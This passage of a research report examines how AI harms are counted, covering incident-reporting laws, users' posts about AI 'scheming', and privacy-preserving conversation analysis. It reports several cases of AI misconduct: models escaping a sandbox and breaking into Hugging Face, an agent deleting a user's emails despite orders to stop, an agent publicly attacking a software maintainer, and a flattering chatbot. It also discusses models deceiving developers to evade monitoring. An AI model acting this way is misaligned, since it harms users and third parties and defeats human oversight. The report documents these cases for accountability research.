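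Annual totals also don't show how the number of harmful conversations changed during 2025. If the paper's assumptions are right and the number of users grew steadily, about four fifths of that year's harmful conversations took place before August. The monthly number would have peaked at over 600,000 in July and fallen to about 130,000 by December, roughly the same as in January 2024, when a seventh as many Americans used chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period. If the assumptions are right, someone who read in early 2026 that harmful conversations had risen by two thirds would not have known that the monthly number had since fallen sharply.

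Few AI harms can be measured as a rate. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because they know how far the cars have driven. Almost every large US employer uses software to screen job applicants, but nobody counts the decisions it influences. In hospitals, it is unclear what to count. A single stay can produce hundreds of AI outputs that no doctor looks at, and the rate of harm depends heavily on whether regulators count every output, only the decisions in which a doctor responded to one, or every patient visit with an AI system running.

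Mengesha and colleagues conclude that conversations about self-harm are too private for incident reporting to capture, and that overseers need surveys and company data instead. Those sources also depend on what people are willing to reveal, including what they tell the chatbot.

### Who must report under the new laws

Since AI companies rarely volunteer incidents, legislators have begun to require reports. The table sets out the main duties.

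| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
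| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | The state | No duty to publish |

The European definition of a serious incident is the broadest. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report anything else.

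Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to produce many reports before the end of 2027. Even then, the reports will go to different national authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to bring them together.

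California's law is already in force but covers much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, in practice a handful of companies. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

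Four kinds of event qualify. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The second is stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the third is loss of control of a model, but both count only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

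A serious incident tested this definition in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own tests. In the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an official at the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

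KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The law has that exclusion only in its clause on deceptive models. A simpler reason is that the break-in apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI published an account anyway and told Bloomberg that it had informed the authorities. But KQED notes that nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar escapes the companies have not disclosed.

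In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Singer et al., 2026), says the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can update its definitions as the technology changes (KPMG, 2026).

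There is no general federal duty to report AI incidents. McGregor describes a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, which would define kinds of incident and begin with voluntary reporting. McGregor would start with security incidents, because governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades and companies accept that this helps them. Collecting evidence that a company's product has hurt people is politically much harder.

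### California's reporting channel for the public

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents. The form must have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, which an ordinary user would rarely know.

The law doesn't require people to give their names when they file a report, but it doesn't guarantee them anonymity either. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, says that the public can submit reports "confidentially". This promise has some legal backing. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or an employer could not obtain one by filing a records request.

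However, the office and the state's attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the privacy of the person who sent the report. This falls well short of the standard that the 1971 commission set for confidential data. An immigrant who had heard what happened to taxpayers' addresses could reasonably hesitate to use the portal.

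Employees who manage catastrophic risks at the developers have much better protection. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. The attorney general will publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, which must not compromise their confidentiality. Similar features helped make pilots willing to report to NASA, but the people who receive the internal reports at developers still work for the company.

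The state does not appear to have published any figures on the portal's use, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the public uses it. The first yearly summary, due from January 1, 2027, may not show this either, because it will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. Under the law, the office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so public reports that no official read would not be counted.

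A low number of reports would be weak evidence about public trust, because few people will witness an incident that qualifies. The harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated would almost certainly fall outside the definition. CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that the law also leaves out disinformation and discrimination. Someone with one of these complaints has no reason to use the portal, even if they trust the state.

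### Whether developers' reports could replace users' reports

For most of the events that SB 53 covers, overseers largely don't need the public's trust, because the law can compel developers to report. Only a developer is likely to know that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a model has deceived the people monitoring it, so overseers lose little information if users are reluctant to report.

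The argument fails for harms that happen to users after a conversation ends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* says that developers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and that finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. A legal duty to report does not change this, because a company can report only what it knows.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people. The developer detects 300 cases itself and learns of another 200 from complaints, so it must report 500. If users then lose trust in the company and send only 50 complaints, it reports 350. The developer has obeyed the law, but the regulator sees reports fall by 30% with no change in the harm. Mandatory reports can therefore be distorted in the same way as voluntary ones, and the distortion would be harder to notice because a regulator might assume that compulsory figures are complete.

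Compulsory disclosure can also miss harms that it was not designed to record, as companies' filings with the US securities regulator show. US companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would care about, and can be sued if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in half of the incidents they studied, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular report. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for example by degrading the news people receive. The companies had not necessarily broken any rule, because the disclosure rule is meant to protect investors.

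Developers can also disclose incidents late, because they may be slow to notice what their systems have done. Hugging Face announced the July break-in on its own, and KQED reports that OpenAI did not say its models were responsible until days later. A 15-day deadline like California's would not have produced an earlier report, even if the incident had qualified, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident.

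The break-in is good evidence against relying on developers alone, but it does not show that adding user reports would have been enough. Hugging Face's customers could hardly have known that another company's AI models had entered its systems. The people running those systems were best placed to catch the intrusion, and they did. Overseers therefore need reports from the owners of systems that AI agents might attack, as well as from users and developers.

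The expert report that California's governor commissioned before SB 53 proposed requiring reports from developers, where the information matters most, and inviting them from users, who may encounter harms that nobody had thought to list. The US cybersecurity agency already accepts both compulsory and voluntary reports through one website. The report also warned that people under-report even when the law requires them to report, and suggested legal protection for those who do. It recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, because some earlier schemes had collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find.

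SB 53 formally follows this advice by requiring developers to report incidents and giving the public a channel to report them. But it applies the same narrow definition of an incident to both. This suits developers far better than users, because the public can officially report only the kinds of incident it is least likely to see.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that avoids this problem. It recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and separately set up a voluntary, anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. Several of the contributors work for insurers, who need data on ordinary losses as well as catastrophes to set their prices. A separate database could accept much smaller harms than the compulsory scheme. Users could also report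 to an institute that neither made the product nor has the power to punish them, though it would still have to persuade them that no other part of the government could obtain their reports.

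## Users' public posts as a source on AI misbehaviour

Some people who catch an AI system misbehaving post a screenshot on X (formerly Twitter). Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched five months of these posts and found 698 incidents, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. The number of cases posted on X certainly rose, but it is much less clear that AI systems had become more likely to misbehave.

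### From three million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert, or only against the user's wishes, so a case could be included without meeting the full definition.

The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. Each post also had to contain either a word that suggested misbehaviour, such as "sabotage", or an alarmed reaction, such as "yikes". This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, reduced them to 183,420.

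A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. To count, a post had to score at least 5, which required clear evidence of misbehaviour and no equally plausible innocent explanation. Only 895 posts met this threshold.

To remove duplicates, software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that described the same kind of behaviour by the same product within 60 days. One case had produced 112 posts and accounted for more than half of the duplicates. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with Claude's help. They counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, but the paper's appendix describes two of them as later reports of cases already on the list. A few such mistakes would hardly change the total.

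The case with 112 posts involved OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to a user's email. It deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking a human maintainer of a widely used software library who had rejected its code. The maintainer wrote about the episode, and the agent's owner later shared the agent's instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. Probably few of the other cases had this much corroboration.

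Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would have removed almost three quarters of them. In a trial on 52 posts, Claude agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the scoring, but the sample was small and many of the posts in the study were about Claude. Since the same model scored every post, any bias would probably affect the total more than the trend.

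### What could produce a fivefold rise

The researchers compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two broader kinds of post on X.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

This comparison deals fairly well with the possibility that people on X were just talking more about AI going wrong. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 still leaves a nearly threefold rise. Over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month, and the paper's regression implies about 27% after controlling for both kinds of discussion. The second figure may be too low, because a real increase in misbehaviour would also make people talk about it more.

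Neither comparison measures how much people were using AI agents. Companies launched several more capable agents during those five months, and an agent that can delete files can cause trouble in many more ways than a chatbot that only answers questions. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, there would be five times as many incidents even if the agents were as obedient as before.

Publicity could raise the count without any change in harm. Removing duplicates prevents a famous case from counting 112 times, but it doesn't remove reports of other cases that people posted because of the famous one. Both the deleted emails and the attack on the maintainer became public in the study's final month, so publicity may have prompted some of that month's 319 incident reports, as it does in stimulated reporting about vaccines. The comparison with other posts would correct for this only if the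 publicity increased general talk about AI as much as it increased detailed first-hand reports.

Users may also have become more willing to post, perhaps because they saw other people's screenshots get attention. Modest increases in both use and posting would together be enough to produce the rise. If agents' workload grew two and a half times and the share of incidents that users posted doubled, the number of posted incidents would go from 65 to 325 a month, even if agents misbehaved no more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that changes in use or reporting could explain the rise, and that they would need to know the total number of interactions to rule this out.

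Later figures from the same centre give more reason for caution. Its Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the monitoring, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But the original study had already found 319 in a 32-day period ending in March. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, there would have been well over 1,000 in July.

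The June figure must have been a little over 150, about half the number in the study's last month. Developers may have fixed some faults in the spring, or the observatory may have changed its method. But people are unlikely to have halved their use of agents and then doubled it, so changes in attention and posting habits probably explain part of the swing. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face in July, and news of that could have prompted people to report their own agents.

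### Whose problems are missing from X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues name several groups that their method misses. Professionals may be unable to share transcripts that contain their employer's confidential material. Less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual. People without an X account do not appear, and many who have one will not bother to post. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026.

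Reddit users describe quite different problems. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) found users there worrying that the chatbot induced delusions, fostered addiction and gave psychological support without supervision. The X study would have excluded many such accounts even if they had been posted on X, because Claude had instructions to mark down posts by people who seemed paranoid or who had long conversations with an AI about its consciousness. This is a sensible way to avoid false reports of scheming, but it excludes some of the people chatbots may have harmed most.

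The method also misses deception that users never discover, so the count could fall if AI systems became better at concealment.

Members of the public also cannot see most of what happens inside AI companies. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relays an Axios report that companies including OpenAI had recorded tens of thousands of incidents, most not known to have caused real-world harm. The observatory had found about 1,600 in 2026 by late August. The two counts probably use different definitions, but posts on X capture only a small part of what companies know.

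Even so, public posts reveal cases that other records leave out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's news-based monitor covers the study and all of its nearly 700 cases in a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

### What people notice that monitors miss

Companies also use software to watch for faults, but it misses many of them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services.

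The 38.3% figure is poor evidence of the share of AI harms that come to light through the public. The reports came from "engineers and customers", and the paper doesn't give the number from each, so Microsoft's own staff could have made most of them. The customers would have included many businesses that build products on Microsoft's services, and most of the incidents were failures such as slow responses or models that would not start.

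The share of incidents that people reported is better evidence of gaps in automated monitoring. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Users often had to point out bad answers because a system can return a useless or offensive reply without a technical error. False alarms made up 6.6% of people's reports, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' reports. But engineers took longer to resolve the incidents that people reported, partly because those reports more often went to the wrong team first. Microsoft has probably improved its monitors since early 2024, so the share may now be lower.

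### Public posts compared with private reports

A user who notices a problem can post about it, tell the company or tell a regulator. Each choice exposes the user differently and gives an overseer different evidence.

| | Public post | Report to the company | Report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the reporter | Anyone can read it, including an employer | The company can usually connect it to an account | Depends on whom the regulator may share it with |
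| Evidence attached | A screenshot or a link to the conversation | The company can add its own logs | What the reporter sends, unless the regulator can demand logs |
| Chance of follow-up | Low, unless the post spreads | The company can repair the fault, but may ignore the report | Only if the problem falls within the regulator's remit |
| Ease of fabrication | Easy with a screenshot, hard with a link | Hard, because the company can check its logs | Fairly easy, unless the regulator can check with the company |

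People who post publicly may reach a larger audience than they expected. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before reviewing the posts, and argue that people shared them to warn others. But their paper links to the posts it uses as examples, so any reader can find out who wrote them. A developer who wanted advice from colleagues might not want to become an example in a government-funded study.

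Links to shared conversations are the best public evidence, because users cannot alter the text and readers can see the whole exchange. But many agents work outside a chat window, so their users can share only screenshots, which are easy to fake. The researchers told Claude to give implausible posts lower scores, and acknowledge that some fakes may remain.

Public posts don't show everything an investigator would need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public records usually leave out an agent's reasoning and browser history, because these can be sensitive. They recommend that companies keep such logs and give them to investigators on request. A private report could then lead to much better evidence than a post, but it would also reveal more about the user.

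Companies sometimes respond to public embarrassment. In 2025, Replit had to update its agent after a user's complaint about it spread on X. The same year, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after people publicly exposed how much it flattered users. This is an even clearer case for public posts, because private feedback had helped to cause the fault. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that OpenAI blamed the problem partly on a training signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

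### Why AI users report or stay silent

Some users do not report AI misbehaviour because they cannot find anywhere to report it. Frik and colleagues, some of whom work for the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback about those features. Others offered feedback categories such as inaccuracy but none for bias or harm, or put the bias and harm categories in a separate menu. When the researchers asked 13 eBay users to report imaginary problems, several of those given serious problems did not use the thumbs-down button because they thought it was just a vote.

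Some of the 13 participants also doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. They became more confident after they tried a form designed specifically for AI, and several said a thank-you message suggested the company would take them seriously. This is evidence only about whether users trust the company to act. The participants came from eBay's own panel of users and received $50 each, so people who distrust eBay were unlikely to be among them.

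Users can also have trouble describing the harm. In *WeAudit* (2025), researchers asked 45 ordinary users to look for harmful output from AI systems and report it on a structured form. Of these, 31 said the form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. A better form might therefore produce more useful reports even if trust stayed the same.

Bad experiences can also discourage people from reporting problems. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* complained to Replika, a companion app, and got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator who suggested that the user had probably tried to bypass the app's safeguards. Another left the app Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational when people raised problems on its discussion server.

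Companies that run AI systems also choose whether to share incidents of misbehaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes two incidents that companies shared on condition of anonymity. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or failed to notice.

Some people report very private harms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 accounts, including some from relatives and partners of the person affected. The form for these second-hand accounts had fields for a name, the affected person's age and country, and the submitter's relationship to that person. These details could easily identify someone, yet people filled in the form. It is impossible to tell how many others saw the questions and gave up.

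There is therefore little direct evidence that distrust of the collector keeps AI users from reporting. The studies of feedback forms and companion apps mostly describe people who think reporting is difficult or pointless, and the posts on X come from people who were willing to speak. No study appears to have asked a representative sample of AI users whether they had been harmed, whether they told anyone and, if not, whether fear of exposure stopped them. The best reason to expect such fear to matter is still the evidence from immigrants, crime victims and pilots, who had more obvious penalties to fear than most people who complain about a chatbot.

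## Conversation data and surveys of AI users

An AI company keeps its users' conversations, so it can discover some harms that nobody reports. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, for example, the company has a copy of it even if that person tells no one. But users send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, and many contain details that users would not want staff to see.

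Anthropic has language models read users' conversations with its Claude chatbot and show its researchers only general patterns. It introduced this system, Clio, in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what the public is searching for without revealing any one person's searches.

### How Clio turns conversations into patterns

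Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps. Suppose that some of Claude's users are asking how to stop taking an antidepressant.

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, such as one million from a single week.
2. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about its features, such as what the user wanted or how worrying the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. One answer might be "The user asked how to stop taking an antidepressant."
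3. Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the conversations into groups whose numbers are close together.
4. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining group and 50 similar answers from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence summary of what the group has in common, again without private information.
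6. A model checks each summary and removes any group whose summary could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

Researchers see the titles, the summaries and the size of each group. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a company could easily afford to repeat it.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original conversations contained identifying information, compared with 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the group summaries. A language model made these judgments, but it judged 98% of the examples correctly in a separate test.

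Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which are the ones an overseer most needs Clio to categorize correctly. The researchers suspect that the data partly explains the lower figure, because Claude had been evasive when they asked it to write such conversations.

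### What users still have to trust

Clio hides conversations from researchers and the public but does not remove them from Anthropic's servers. A few employees can still read them for purposes such as enforcing the company's rules.

Anthropic also uses a version of Clio for safety work that skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts, which they need to do to ban people who abuse the service. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* is mostly about the research version and describes the safety version at the end. In the antidepressant example, staff could use the safety version to find the people who asked, whereas the research version could show only that many people were asking. Users therefore have to trust Anthropic to keep the two uses separate.

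They also have to trust that the privacy steps work, because Clio offers no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and concluded that layered protections like these are insufficient without such a guarantee. Before publishing some results in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The specialists spent two weeks trying and could not, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). This is reassuring about those results, but later ones could still reveal more. The specialists did link one group to a popular piece of open-source software, and in response Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This should improve privacy but will also hide more of the rarer problems.

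Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that some people might find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, but they chose to describe it openly. Honest notices about data sharing slightly lowered census returns in 2000, so openness about Clio could make some users less willing to confide in Claude.

### What the patterns reveal about harm

Clio has found problems that Anthropic's other safeguards missed. In one case, it revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio's ratings of how worrying conversations were with what Anthropic's automated filters flagged. The filters often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs.

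Most of these cases involved people who were misusing Claude and had no reason to report themselves. Harm to users is harder to find because the record ends with the conversation. If someone stops taking a medicine on Claude's advice and ends up in hospital, the conversation may look just like many others that did no harm.

Conversation data are better at measuring exposure, the number of cases in which a harm could have occurred. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies using Clio. One of them, at Stanford University, found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. People were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Incident databases have no comparable measure. OpenAI's figure of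 0.15% of weekly users showing signs of suicidal planning also measures exposure.

Using Clio to estimate how often conversations go wrong is much riskier. Anthropic strongly advises against treating the group summaries as measurements of how common a harm is. If a researcher asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. The summaries also tend to exaggerate, and may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The 94% accuracy figure applies only to conversation topics, and the 2024 tests did not cover judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including one for conversations with nothing wrong.

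Rare harms can be missed altogether. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, which is almost certainly too few to form a group. The research version also leaves out business accounts and the programming interface (API) through which other companies build products on Claude. Conversations from a companion app built this way would not be in the sample, even if they went badly.

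Outside researchers cannot fully check the results either. The three research teams chose their own questions and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but they saw only summaries and totals. Anthropic removed or altered less than 5% of the groups of conversations in each study, for example when a summary explained how to get around its safeguards. A poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

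The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who had accepted free access to OpenAI's models. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude. WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts and more casual and creative use in general, so it cannot replace a company's own data.

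### Which settings affect safety analysis

Most privacy settings in ChatGPT and Claude limit training on conversations but leave them available for safety analysis, at least for a while. The table shows how the settings applied to personal accounts in late 2026. It draws on help articles including Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

| User's choice | Effect on training | What the company can still analyse for safety |
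|---|---|---|
| Turn off training in ChatGPT | New conversations no longer train models | Stored conversations |
| Turn off training in Claude | Only conversations flagged for safety review can train models | Stored conversations, including flagged ones |
| Use a temporary chat in ChatGPT | No training unless the user saves the chat | A copy, for up to 30 days |
| Use an incognito chat in Claude | No training | A copy, normally for 30 days |
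| Delete a conversation in Claude | No future training | Usually nothing after 30 days, but flagged conversations for up to two years |
| Run a model on one's own computer | No training | Nothing |

OpenAI lists four reasons why its staff or contractors may read users' conversations: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping the user or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Turning off training rules out only the last of these, though someone who does so may believe that nobody will read their conversations.

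Temporary chats give more protection because the copy is not kept permanently. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep the copy for safety purposes. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says the company keeps copies on its business plans for safety, but does not say whether Clio can sample incognito chats.

Deleting conversations is the most complete option within either chatbot, although Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company can keep the safety scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. OpenAI also removes deleted conversations within 30 days, unless it has already removed the details that link them to an account or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

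Users can give up some privacy when they report a bad answer. If a ChatGPT user who has turned off training clicks the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic stores the whole reported conversation for up to five years, but disconnects it from the user's identity before using it. Someone who receives dangerous advice in a very personal conversation therefore has a good reason not to report it. A company that wanted more such reports could let users send feedback that it would use only for safety.

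Users' decisions about whether to let a company train on their data can also affect research. One of the three outside groups, METR, studied how much time people save with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its sample included only users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. If people who work on confidential software were more likely to refuse, the study would underrepresent them, and they may save more or less time than other users.

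People who run a model on their own computer do not appear in the data at all, because no company receives their conversations. Running a model locally takes some technical skill, so it is probably more common among programmers than among teenagers using companion apps.

### Businesses that refused to let Anthropic keep their data

Some businesses have agreements under which an AI company stores none of their prompts or replies. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking at several requests together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security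 tools can detect in another.

Microsoft responded by limiting its employees' use of the model, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge based on unnamed sources. This is evidence of changed behaviour and not just worry, but Microsoft is a large company with trade secrets to protect and other models to use, so its response is weak evidence of whether individuals would do the same.

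In August, OpenAI said it was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety warning without revealing the customer's prompts or the replies. Anthropic then eased its data retention rule. Under the terms in its *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can choose zero retention for their internal applications until Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data on servers the customer controls. But 30-day retention is still the default for Anthropic's most capable models, so the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Filters that check requests as they arrive still apply to everyone.

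Individual users have not gained the same choice. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its free or paid personal plans. The stored data will therefore likely become less complete for businesses, which can negotiate, but still cover most of what individuals write.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also prevent a company from keeping its promises to users. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data from businesses using OpenAI's API (The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data, including deleted chats*).

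The court issued its May order to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The publishers suspected that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. At a hearing in January, Judge Ona Wang had suggested that users who heard about the case might delete such conversations to hide what they had done, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*. The surviving conversations would then make copyright infringement look rarer than it was. An overseer studying harm faces the same selection bias, because users may be quickest to delete the conversations that went worst.

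Until September 26, 2025, OpenAI had to preserve newly deleted data, so someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not rely on it disappearing within 30 days. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving data it already held, except for data from Switzerland, the UK and the European Economic Area. It has also fought a demand from the Times for 20 million conversations (OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*).

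Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the order could undermine users' trust. OpenAI was fighting the order, so it had an interest in saying this. The company could test the claim by checking whether people used more temporary chats, or wrote less about sensitive subjects, in the weeks after it published *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) on June 5. A change could have other causes, as the dispute over emergency calls in Milwaukee showed, but it would be much better evidence than a prediction by one side in a lawsuit.

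### New terms and disclosure to the police

When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, it did not train its models on users' conversations by default. In autumn 2025 it began to use consumer conversations for training if users allowed it, and to keep those conversations for up to five years (Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). The new policy applied only to new and resumed conversations, so it was a milder change of use than passing taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. But a user who had chosen Claude because of the earlier policy might reasonably wonder whether the policy would change again.

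A further update took effect in July 2026. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the update lets Anthropic give conversations to law enforcement based on the company's own "good faith belief". In its summary, Anthropic mentions only that the update clarifies when it may share data with third parties. Many users would probably read the first description as a threat and hardly notice the second, so the update's effect on their behaviour may depend on which description they see.

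Anthropic also publishes counts of government requests for user data, and one of these reports records no emergency requests. The count covers requests from the authorities, so it might not include cases when Anthropic contacted the police on its own initiative. In any case, users may react to what they expect a company to do, as many immigrant taxpayers seem to have done with the tax authority.

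Chatbot users may not react as strongly. Most participants in the interviews about empathic chatbots took no steps to protect their privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide much better evidence by publishing how many people turn off the use of their chats for training and how that number changes after bad news. The NHS publishes figures every week for its health-record opt-out, but the help articles explaining the chatbot settings give none.

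### Asking users directly

Conversations do not show what happened afterwards or what users thought of the outcome, so companies also run surveys. Anthropic built a version of Claude that conducts interviews, and first tested it on 1,250 professionals (Anthropic). For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part. *What 81,000 people* reports that 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages.

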